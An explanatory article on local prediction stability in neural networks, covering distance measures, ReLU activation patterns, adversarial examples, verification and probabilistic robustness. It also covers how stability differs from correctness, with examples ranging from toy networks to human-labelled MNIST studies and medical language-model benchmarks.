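# Local prediction stability in neural networks: what it means, how it is checked, and what it does not show about a model's reasons

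## Scores, labels and small changes to an input

A neural network has local prediction stability at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of that one. For example, a network that labels a photograph "stop sign" is stable there if no alteration within that distance changes the label. Most of the literature calls this property local robustness. A stable prediction can still be wrong, and the computation behind it can change while the label stays the same, so stability does not show whether the prediction is right or which features of the input produced it.

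Researchers study the property partly because they can define it mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. But the requirement that small changes to an input should not change the output applies to almost any task, and it can be written as a formula once "small" is defined precisely. Albarghouthi calls it the most-studied correctness property of neural networks.

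### From scores to a label

A trained neural network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. The input numbers are features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, which do not change afterwards.

A classifier is a network that assigns each input a label from a fixed set. It computes a number, called a score, for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. Papers often call the scores logits and write the prediction rule as "argmax", the index of the largest score, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) does.

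Suppose an image classifier with three labels scores a photograph 2.1 for "cat", 1.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "truck". It labels the photograph "cat" because that score is the highest. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the final values are positive and add up to one. Here softmax gives about 59%, 36% and 5%. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so it never changes the label, and it doesn't matter for most questions about stability.

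The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest, 0.5 in this example. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of work on how fast a network's output can change, calls this gap the class margin and distinguishes it from the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the input that produces another label. Multiplying every score by ten raises the class margin from 0.5 to 5 but changes no labels, so the input margin stays the same. A large class margin is therefore evidence of stability only when combined with a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

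With two labels, a single score is enough. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) subtract the second label's score from the first's, so the result is positive where the first label scores higher and negative where the second does. The margin is the result's distance from zero, and the inputs where the result equals zero form the decision boundary. The score changes continuously with the input, but the label changes only when the input crosses the boundary, so the score can change a lot without changing the label.

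### Distance between inputs

An image of three pixels has the brightness values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. An altered copy has the values (0.53, 0.20, 0.76), so the changes are +0.03, 0 and −0.04. How far apart are the two images?

Suppose one feature of an input changes by 0.03 and another by 0.04. The size of the overall change can be measured in several ways. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature, ignoring its sign, which here is 0.04. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists two more measures in common use: L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes (0.07 here), and L0, which counts the features that changed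 (two here).

Whether a change counts as small depends on the measure. If all three pixels shift by 0.04, the L-infinity distance is still 0.04, but the L2 distance rises to about 0.07. The gap widens with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 features. Shifting every feature by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, gives an L2 distance of about 1.5. Changing one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 gives an L2 distance of 1. The single-pixel change is therefore smaller by L2, although a viewer would be less likely to notice the faint shift across the whole image.

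That is one reason much work on images uses L-infinity. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so there is no good reason for a classifier's output to change if every pixel changes by less than that. Huang and colleagues argue that a distance between inputs should ideally match how similar the inputs seem to people, a higher standard that none of these simple formulas meets in general. Choosing a distance is even harder outside images. Age in years and income in dollars have no natural common scale, so someone has to pick one before any distance between two loan applicants means much.

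A distance measure gives "nearby" an exact meaning. The ball of radius epsilon around an input is the set of all inputs whose distance from it is at most epsilon. For the three-pixel image, the L2 ball is round, and the L-infinity "ball" is a cube with sides twice epsilon long. When epsilon is 0.04, the first altered copy is on a face of the cube, and so belongs to the L-infinity ball, but it is outside the L2 ball. A claim that a prediction is stable "within 0.04" is therefore incomplete without the distance measure.

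### Gradients, ReLU units and activation patterns

The gradient of a score at an input lists, for each feature, the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes and the others stay fixed. This gradient is computed with the weights fixed, whereas the gradients used in training describe the effect of changing the weights.

If the gradient at the three-pixel image is (2, −1, 0.5), then changing the pixels by +0.03, 0 and −0.04 changes the score by about 2 × 0.03 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04. This figure is approximate because the gradient may differ between the original image and the changed one, depending on the parts of the network.

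The most important part here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Albarghouthi describes the unit as turning on or off depending on its input. A layer is a row of units that all receive the same numbers, and a deep network feeds each layer's outputs into the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs.

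The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which units are on and which are off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write it as a string of 1s and 0s, with a 1 for each unit whose output is positive and a 0 for each unit whose output is zero.

Huang and colleagues give a small example whose first layer has two inputs and three units. The units receive 4x1 + x2, −2x2 and −x1 + x2. At the input (0, 1) these sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the first and third units are on, the second is off, and the pattern is 1, 0, 1. If, for simplicity, the score were the total of the three outputs, then with this pattern it would equal (4x1 + x2) + (−x1 + x2) = 3x1 + 2x2, with gradient (3, 2). At the input (1, 0.5) the sums are 4.5, −1 and −0.5. The third unit is now off, so the score is 4x1 + x2 and the gradient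 is (4, 1).

The same thing happens in ReLU networks of any size. As long as the pattern stays fixed, each unit either passes on its sum or contributes nothing, so the network's output is one weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into regions, one for each pattern, and the gradient can change only at a border between them. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) states that the network has a constant slope over each region.

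Crossing a border usually changes the linear function, but not always. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) notes that when a whole layer is off, many different patterns can share the same linear function. Not every conceivable pattern occurs, either. Stargalla and colleagues draw a network with two inputs and six units that has only seven of 64 conceivable patterns. They prove that finding the exact number of patterns for a given network is intractable in general, under standard assumptions about computation, even with only one hidden layer.

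### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers began studying stability because they found that networks lacked it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the closest image to each original that the same network would label differently. The search minimised the L2 size of the change while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, it found changes that a person could not see. AlexNet labelled every altered image in one set "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. For networks that read handwritten digits, the average was larger, around 0.06.

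Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images adversarial examples. Networks often still labeled images correctly under heavy random noise, so testing with noise would not have revealed the weakness. Other networks, including ones with a different architecture and ones trained on different images, often mislabeled the same altered images, so the cause was not specific to one training run.

Battista Biggio and co-workers had independently reached a similar result. According to Brau and colleagues, Biggio's group came to the question from computer security and showed that someone could evade support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and neural networks by deliberately changing the input. The group treated finding that change as a minimisation problem. Researchers still use the terms "attack" and "defence", although the phenomenon needs no attacker and Huang and colleagues' definition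 does not include one. They define an adversarial example as an input close to a correctly labelled one, where a person would give both inputs the same label but the network does not.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that invisible changes to an input can matter so much because deep networks behave in a largely linear way. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Their argument uses only the gradient, which is the same everywhere in a linear model. If every feature moves by epsilon in whichever direction raises the score, the L-infinity distance is epsilon however many features there are, but the score rises by epsilon times the number of features times the average absolute value of the weights.

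The colour image above has 150,528 features. If each feature changes by 1/255, each weight has size 0.01, and the changes all move the score the same way, the score moves by about 5.9, more than ten times the cat's margin of 0.5. If the directions of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.015, which is why random noise is harmless.

In a linear model, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the score. The hypothesis for deep networks is that ReLU networks and others like them behave linearly enough over short distances for the same to happen. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it by computing input changes as if the networks were linear and testing them on real networks. One such change altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, at an epsilon of 0.007, which is the smallest step in an 8-bit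 image after the network's own rescaling. They did not conclude that every network must be fragile, because a network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists such changes. However, ordinary training does not require the network to learn one.

Over the next decade, some researchers built better searches for harmful changes, and others looked for ways to prove that no such change exists within a given distance of an input.

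### A network with two inputs

A classifier with 150,528 features is too large to follow by hand. A much smaller network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 2, and a single score:

score = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 − 0.5

The label is "yes" when the score is positive and "no" otherwise.

The formula simplifies to max(x1, x2) − 0.5, the larger of the two inputs minus a half. If x1 is larger than x2, the unit is on and outputs x1 − x2; adding x2 leaves x1, so the score is x1 − 0.5. Otherwise, the unit outputs zero and the score is x2 − 0.5. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, uses the same identity, max(s, t) = t + ReLU(s − t), as the first step towards networks that compute the maximum of six numbers.

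In the formula, x2 also reaches the output without passing through a unit, which a strictly layered network does not allow. Myrisiotis passes a number t through a layer unchanged by writing t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). Since x2 is never negative here, ReLU(x2) equals x2, so one hidden layer with two units is enough.

At the input (1.02, 1.00) the first term is ReLU(0.02) = 0.02. The score is 0.02 + 1.00 − 0.5 = 0.52, and the label is "yes".

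## What local prediction stability means

The two-input network labels (1.02, 1.00) "yes", and whether that label is locally stable depends on the labels it gives to inputs nearby. Write f(x) for the label a network gives to an input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between x and another input x′. The network is stable at x within ε (epsilon) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

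Brau and colleagues call a network "ε-robust" at x if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same label as x. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) states the same condition. A single input within that distance that gets a different label makes the condition false.

### What the definition leaves open

Nobody can check the condition without first choosing an input, a distance, a radius and an output to compare.

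Stability is a property of a network at a particular input, so "this network is stable" is an incomplete statement. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, observe that researchers have no principled way to choose which inputs to check, so they usually pick them ad hoc. A stability claim must also specify which x′ count as inputs. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that tools based on automated reasoning treat every combination of feature values as possible. Suppose the only counterexample near a 60-year-old loan applicant is a 59-year-old with 58 years of employment. The prediction is unstable unless a rule excludes that combination.

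The set of nearby inputs can be defined without a distance formula. The ISO/IEC standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of a car and all the images produced by rotating it by up to 5 degrees. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) describes a neighbourhood that researchers use to study fairness, which contains all inputs that match the original except in one sensitive feature, such as gender.

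Whether a network counts as locally stable depends on the radius as well as the distance measure. A network that is stable within a radius of 0.1 is also stable within 0.05, but it may not be stable within 0.2. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the distance measure and the radius as part of the specification.

Finally, some definitions compare f(x′) with the true label, whereas local prediction stability involves only the network's own labels, f(x′) and f(x). *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition based on the true label. If a network labels a dog "cat" throughout the ball, its prediction is stable but does not meet that definition. Casadio and colleagues prefer a comparison with the network's current output where possible, because a training penalty based on the true label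 applies to ordinary mistakes as well as instability.

### The stability radius

Instead of fixing ε in advance, one can find the stability radius at x, which is the largest distance r such that no change to the input smaller than r changes the label.

In the two-input network the score is max(x1, x2) − 0.5, so the label is "no" only when both inputs are 0.5 or less. From (1.02, 1.00), the label changes to "no" only if x1 falls by at least 0.52 and x2 by at least 0.50. The L-infinity distance is the larger of the two changes, so the stability radius, which is the distance to the nearest input labeled "no", is 0.52. One input at that distance is (0.50, 0.50), where the score is zero. The prediction is therefore stable for every ε below 0.52, but not for ε = 0.52.

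For the same network and input, the radius depends on which distance is used. It is √(0.52² + 0.50²), or about 0.72, under L2 and 1.02 under L1. Under L0, which counts changed features, it is 2, because changing either feature alone to any value between 0 and 2 leaves the label at "yes".

### Small changes to text

A text consists of words rather than numbers, so L-infinity and L2 don't apply to it directly. For typing errors, the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one text into another. Even a ball of radius 1 can contain texts that should have a different label from the original. For example, the ball around "The drug is now safe" contains "The drug is noww safe", which means the same, and "The drug is not safe", which means the opposite.

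For synonyms, one can list the permitted replacements for each word and take every sentence they produce. If each word has four synonyms, a ten-word sentence has about 9.8 million versions and a twenty-word sentence about 95 trillion. The set is finite and exact, but its sentences keep the original meaning only if the listed replacements fit the context. For example, "bright" can replace "clever" in a sentence about a student but not in one about a plan to avoid tax.

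The set of a text's paraphrases is even harder to define. A paraphrase can change every word and the order of the ideas, so it may be far from the original by edit distance even though it means the same thing. There is no formula for whether two texts have the same meaning, so a person or another model has to judge each one. Researchers can test whether a prediction stays the same on a sample of paraphrases, but they can't prove that it does for all of them without an exact definition of the set.

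The distance between two texts can also depend on the direction of the change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the example of inserting and deleting tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. If only deletions count as small changes, a small change can turn "a very safe drug" into "a safe drug", but not the reverse. This matters for a system in use because someone may already have altered the text it receives. To cover the original text, a guarantee has to extend over what the paper calls the inverse ball, here the texts that deletions could have turned into the one received.

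### Stable labels and stable scores

The definition so far compares labels. Two other versions compare scores, and papers use the word "robustness" for all three. Write F(x) for the score of a network with two labels. For every x′ in the ball, the three versions require:

- f(x′) = f(x), so the label stays the same;
- |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ δ, so the score changes by at most a fixed amount δ (delta);
- |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ L · d(x, x′), so the score changes by at most L times the change in the input.

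The last, the Lipschitz condition, implies the fixed bound: no input in the ball is further than ε from x, so the score cannot change by more than Lε. The fixed bound does not imply the Lipschitz condition, as Casadio and colleagues show. For example, a score that is flat except for a rise of 0.1 over an input distance of 0.0001 never changes by more than 0.1, but it satisfies the Lipschitz condition across the rise only if L is at least 1,000.

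Neither condition on the score is enough to keep the label the same. At (0.51, 0.40) the two-input network's score is 0.01. Within 0.02 of that input the score changes by at most 0.02, but at (0.49, 0.40) it is −0.01 and the label changes to "no". Limiting the score's change to δ guarantees the same label only when δ is smaller than the margin. With more than two labels, δ must be smaller than half the margin, because the highest score can fall while another rises. The earlier photograph, with scores of 2.1 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", keeps its label if every score changes by less than 0.25.

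The Lipschitz condition guarantees that the label cannot change within ε if Lε is smaller than the margin, so the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by L. In the two-input network, the larger input value cannot change by more than the largest change to either input, so L is 1 under L-infinity. The margin at (1.02, 1.00) is 0.52, so the guaranteed radius is also 0.52, which is exactly the stability radius. Under L2, L is also 1 and the guarantee is again 0.52, which is correct but smaller than the true radius of about 0.72.

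A stable label implies little about how much the score varies. Every input within 0.5 of (1.02, 1.00) gets "yes", but the score ranges from 0.02 to 1.02. The label can never satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because it jumps at the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues therefore explain that a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores satisfy the condition.

Casadio and colleagues measured how much these versions differ in practice. They trained small networks on images of clothing and of traffic signs, then used Marabou, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, to check each version on test images. The clothing network trained for the Lipschitz condition kept its scores within the fixed bound on 100% of the images, but met the label condition on only 34%. Their label condition requires the true label, so images the network already misclassified also count as failures. None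 of their networks met the Lipschitz condition on any image at the value of L they chose.

A version of local prediction stability common in training requires the true label's softmax value to stay above a threshold. If the threshold is at least 0.5, no other label can have a higher value. A threshold of 0.4 doesn't guarantee this, since the true label could have 0.42 and another label 0.50.

Only the score versions apply to networks that output a quantity. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a network that steers a centimetre-scale drone by shifting its centre of mass. They trained the network to satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but checked a fixed bound instead because their verification software could not include the input distance in the formula. The version a paper reports can therefore depend on what the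 software can express.

### The worst case and the typical case

If ε is 0.6, the ball around (1.02, 1.00) is a square in which x1 runs from 0.42 to 1.62 and x2 from 0.40 to 1.60. The label is "no" only where both are 0.5 or less. That takes up 0.08 of the 1.2 available to x1 and 0.10 of the 1.2 available to x2, so the share of the square with the label "no" is

(0.08 / 1.2) × (0.10 / 1.2) ≈ 0.0056, or about 0.56%.

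The prediction is unstable within 0.6 under the definition above, which is a worst-case definition. But if random noise makes every point of the square equally likely, the label stays "yes" about 99.4% of the time. That percentage measures probabilistic stability, which *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines as the probability that a prediction stays the same when a random change is drawn from a stated distribution.

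Mangal and colleagues argue that a worst-case standard can be too strict where there is no attacker, because some inputs in a ball may almost never occur and engineers might accept a failure at one of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) similarly argues for training networks to withstand most changes rather than all. It presents this as a middle course between ordinary training, which is accurate but brittle, and worst-case training, which is overly conservative.

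The percentage depends on the noise. Suppose a sensor fault shifts both inputs by the same amount, anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 with equal probability. The label becomes "no" whenever the shift is −0.52 or lower, which happens 0.08 / 1.2 of the time, or 6.7%. Failures are twelve times as common as before, although the ball and the network are the same. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) aims for a conservative estimate when the distribution of the changes is unknown.

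A high percentage is also weak evidence about the worst case when there are many features. Suppose a network computes the maximum of ten inputs minus 0.5, and every input is 1.00. Its stability radius under L-infinity is 0.50. Within a radius of 0.6, a random change produces "no" only if all ten inputs land in the lowest twelfth of their range, which happens about once in 62 billion tries. Sampling would almost certainly miss such a counterexample, although one is easy to write down. With random sampling, Casadio and colleagues got pass rates of 100% for the fixed bound on scores and over 98% for the softmax threshold, but they set these results aside as deceptively high. When they used Marabou to check an ordinarily trained clothing network, the network kept its scores within the fixed bound on only 0.5% of test images.

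### Why no classifier is stable everywhere

A network is globally robust if its predictions are stable at every input. No classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected input space has this property, so stability cannot be proved once for all inputs. A space is connected, in the sense needed here, if one can move continuously from any input to any other without leaving it.

If a network labels one input "yes" and another "no", we can move from the first to the second in steps shorter than ε. The label must change during at least one step. The two inputs at the ends of that step are less than ε apart and have different labels, so the network is unstable within ε at both. This argument works for any ε above zero.

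Izza and Marques-Silva prove the result for real-valued features and extend it to discrete ones. Discrete features have a smallest possible step, so if the allowed change is smaller than that step, the input cannot change and every prediction is trivially stable. The same problem arises once the allowed change is at least as large as the step.

They argue that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that results declaring networks robust at sampled inputs, including results from the annual verification competition VNN-COMP, are necessarily incorrect. Their own example suggests a narrower conclusion. They trained a one-feature classifier whose label changes at about 0.6946. The classifier is stable at the training point 0.7 for any ε below about 0.0054, even though it isn't stable for any ε at the boundary. The theorem refutes the inference from stability at sampled points to stability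 everywhere, but it doesn't affect a proof about one stated input.

Researchers have weakened the global property to make it achievable. Leino and colleagues let the network refuse to answer, and require only that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different labels. A refusal does not count as a label, and the refused inputs form a strip between regions with different labels. Leino and colleagues also prove that if the network is stable within ε at two inputs with different labels, those inputs must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the ε-balls around them would overlap, and a shared point would need both labels. A network that refuses every input satisfies the weakened property, so the property is useful only together with accuracy.

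*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead restricts the claim to inputs whose margin exceeds some threshold, and searches for the lowest threshold at which the claim holds. In the two-input network, every input whose score is more than 0.1 from zero is stable within 0.1 under L-infinity. A lower threshold would fail because an input with a score of exactly 0.1 can drop to zero. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several other definitions of global robustness and concludes that the field still lacks a precise one.

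### Averages over a test set

Researchers check stability at each input in a test set and report the share of inputs where the prediction is stable. The most common figure is robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the probability that the network labels an input correctly and its prediction is stable within ε. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and its predictions are stable at 70 of those 90 and at 5 of the 10 it gets wrong. Its robust accuracy is 70%, although its predictions are stable at 75% of the images.

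The figure also depends on how the property is checked. Casadio and colleagues distinguish the share of inputs for which the property holds throughout the ball from the share for which a particular attack finds no counterexample. The second share is always at least as high as the first, because an attack can miss counterexamples.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe such averages as a way to estimate global robustness. They write that an average helps designers compare networks but does not provide a guarantee for unchecked balls. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they found that the two closest test images are 0.33 apart under L-infinity. Balls of radius 0.1 around the test images would therefore not touch, and the inputs between them would remain unchecked.

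### Stability, sensitivity and relevance in the ISO/IEC standard

ISO/IEC published the standard mentioned above in August 2023 under the number 24029-2:2023. It covers the use of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. The standard sets out four properties, each with its own criterion. One is reachability, which concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment. The other three are:

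| Property | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output remains the same when the inputs change |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change |
| Relevance | The ranking of an input by its impact on the output, compared with all other inputs |

The standard's notion of stability covers networks that predict quantities as well as those that assign labels. A stability property can be closed, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or open, such as the size of the largest stable domain. For a classifier, these correspond to stability within a given ε and to the stability radius. In either form, the criterion has to hold throughout the stated domain, not just for a set of examples. The standard recommends a stability criterion where people already know that the right answer should be similar across the domain, and advises against it for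 chaotic systems, except to compare networks.

The standard gives sensitivity its own use, although the term sounds like the opposite of stability. An analyst measures how much the output varies and which inputs influence the variation, then compares the result with what experts expect. One note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative. This conflicts with the definition directly above the note and looks like a drafting error.

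Relevance is how much each input contributes to the output. The stability radius of 0.52 at (1.02, 1.00) does not show which of x1 and x2 contributes more, so relevance must be determined separately even when a prediction is stable.

### Two other meanings of "stability"

Local prediction stability concerns one trained network and many inputs. In learning theory, "stability" often describes a learning algorithm instead. An algorithm is stable if removing or replacing one training example has little effect on the predictions of the network it produces. Reshef and colleagues combine the two ideas to protect the privacy of people in the training data. They require every input in a neighbourhood to get the same label from the network trained on all the data and from each network trained with one entry left out. A dataset of 10,000 entries would require training 10,001 networks, so they train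 a small fraction of them and estimate the range of the others' weights.

"Stability" can also mean agreement between models trained separately on the same data. In the Bank of England staff working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) compared networks that predict credit card default and stock returns. The networks differed only in settings such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Their predictions were similar, but the explanations for those predictions differed. Such agreement does not establish local stability, because networks can agree on an applicant's original data and all change their labels after the same small change to that data.

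## Stable predictions that should have changed

A classifier that outputs "yes" for every input is useless, but it is stable at every input and within every radius, because no change to the input can alter its label. The proof that no classifier is stable everywhere does not apply to it, because the proof assumes the classifier outputs at least two labels.

A network that responds to its inputs can also be stable and wrong. Suppose the inputs of the two-input network are the pressures in a car's two brake circuits, and the car is safe only if both exceed 0.5. The network outputs "yes" when either pressure exceeds 0.5. At (1.02, 1.00) that output is right, and the stability radius under L-infinity is 0.52. At (1.02, 0.30) one circuit has failed and "yes" is wrong, but the radius is still 0.52 because the label changes only when x1 falls to 0.50.

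### Which label a test compares with

A test of stability changes an input and compares the network's new label with some other label. The result depends heavily on which one. Suppose 60 of 100 test inputs have the true label "yes" and the rest "no":

| What the label of the altered input has to match | Score of a classifier that always answers "yes" |
|---|---|
| The network's own label for the original input | 100% |
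| The true label of the original input | 60% |
| The true label of the altered input, when every change reverses the truth | 40% |

Local prediction stability compares the network's predictions on nearby inputs with its prediction on the original input, while robust accuracy compares them with the original input's true label. Robust accuracy therefore assumes that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. If a change within the ball turns a 3 into a 5, a network that predicts "5" is counted as wrong.

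The only way to avoid this problem is to compare each prediction with the true label of the altered input. That requires an oracle, which is a source of the right label for any input, usually people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers settled on small changes because definitions that rely on an oracle are hard to work with. They assumed that a small enough change never alters the right answer.

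### Different images with identical scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues looked for changes that alter what an image shows but not the network's output, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. They called the resulting images invariance-based adversarial examples and the underlying fault excessive invariance.

To find them, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Unlike an ordinary network, which discards information as it computes its scores, theirs turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains. Some of these numbers are the scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one image with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to get a new image. It looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first.

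On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, the content of a photograph could be replaced completely without changing any of the network's 1,000 scores. The network's error rate was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for the standard networks used for comparison. A gradient-based search found the same weakness in ResNet152, a standard classifier that cannot be run backwards, although the scores matched only approximately.

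Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this stability to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for labeling the training images correctly. A few highly predictive features can be enough for that, and the network then gains nothing from using the other features that distinguish a goldfinch from a pineapple.

Their changes had no size limit, so they don't conflict with a claim of stability within a small ball. Without a limit, it is also too easy to find examples where the correct label changes but the network's prediction doesn't. Tramèr and colleagues point out that one could start from an image of an 8 and pick any image of another digit that the network misclassifies as an 8. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that such examples also exist inside the ball, and that classifiers trained for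 stability are more prone to them than ordinary ones.

### A certified network and forty human readers

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the MNIST handwritten digits, using people's labels as the correct answers. For each of 100 test images, a program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits, found the closest match and used it to alter the original within a permitted distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

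At an L-infinity distance of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of the images. At 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, while the hand-made images succeeded 88% of the time. When the limit was on the number of changed pixels (L0), the program succeeded on 55%, changing about 26 of an image's 784 pixels on average. People all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

One of the tested networks came with a certificate, a proof that for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 could move the network's label away from the original image's true label. On the program's 100 altered images at that distance, the network still gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's labels on only 63%. On the hand-made images, they matched on 12%. The proof correctly established that the labels would stay the same, but for many of these images they should have changed.

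Other networks designed for stability also did badly. On the program's successful alterations at a radius of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a design with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, agreed 8% of the time. Across a series of networks trained for different radii, agreement fell as the radius grew. Even the ordinary network agreed with people only about half the time, so training for stability seems to have worsened an existing fault.

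The labelling study covers only MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only image task on which anyone had made networks stable at large radii. They expected the same trade-off to appear on other tasks once networks could be made that stable there.

### Why too large a radius forces errors

For any input x, let ε\*(x) be the distance to the nearest input with a different true label. If a network labels x correctly and its prediction is stable within some distance ε larger than ε\*(x), it gives that nearest input the same label as x and so mislabels it. This holds for any architecture and training method.

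In the brake example, the car is safe at the input (1.02, 0.60) but not if the second pressure drops by 0.10, to 0.50, so ε\* is 0.10. Any network that correctly outputs "yes" at (1.02, 0.60) and is stable within 0.2 of that input must also output "yes" at (1.02, 0.50), where the right answer is "no". The two-input network makes this mistake, since its stability radius at (1.02, 0.60) is 0.52.

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the same uniform grey image. A network that is stable within this radius at every image must therefore give every image the label it gives the grey one, which makes it a constant classifier.

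### Whether a better distance would help

The forced errors result from a specification that sets the radius too large, at 0.4, rather than from stability itself. When ε is smaller than ε\*(x), a network can be stable and correct throughout the ball.

But a smaller radius doesn't remove the effect in practice. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more prone to invariance-based examples than an ordinary network. A small radius also doesn't cover larger changes that shouldn't affect the prediction. In one of their ImageNet examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of 19 under L2, and random noise of the same size leaves the bird plainly visible. No single radius handles both changes correctly, because stability within 20 would require the network to call the pineapple a goldfinch, and stability within 18 would not cover the noise.

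According to Tramèr and colleagues, a distance follows meaning only if, for any input x, every input with the same true label is closer to x than every input with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every new input correctly by keeping one correctly labelled example of each class and using the label of the nearest one. Building the distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and having it would make the network largely unnecessary.

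Partial knowledge of meaning is easier to get. For example, people know that a slightly rotated 3 is still a 3. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, their networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but the networks trained for stability over large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Language models that miss a decisive edit

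The test needs no distance measure if someone can work out the right answer after each edit. Several experiments with language models change a few words or a number so that the correct answer changes, then check whether the model's answer changes with it.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) measures both kinds of failure separately on mathematics questions. It changes a single number in a question and measures how often the model still gives the old answer. It also rewords questions without changing their answers and measures accuracy. A model that always repeated the original correct answer would get every reworded question right and every question with a changed number wrong.

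The highest rates of predictions that wrongly stayed the same come from medicine. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. In the second description of each pair, a language model replaced the findings that pointed to the original diagnosis with ones that pointed to its closest rival. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1% of them. Of the cases each model first diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 kept the original diagnosis after the edit in 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. GPT-5 switched to the new correct diagnosis in about 29% and named another disease in the rest.

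These rates probably overstate the problem for typical patients. Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two diagnoses were almost equally probable. The three models also got only 42% to 54% of the unedited cases right, so some of those correct answers may have been luck.

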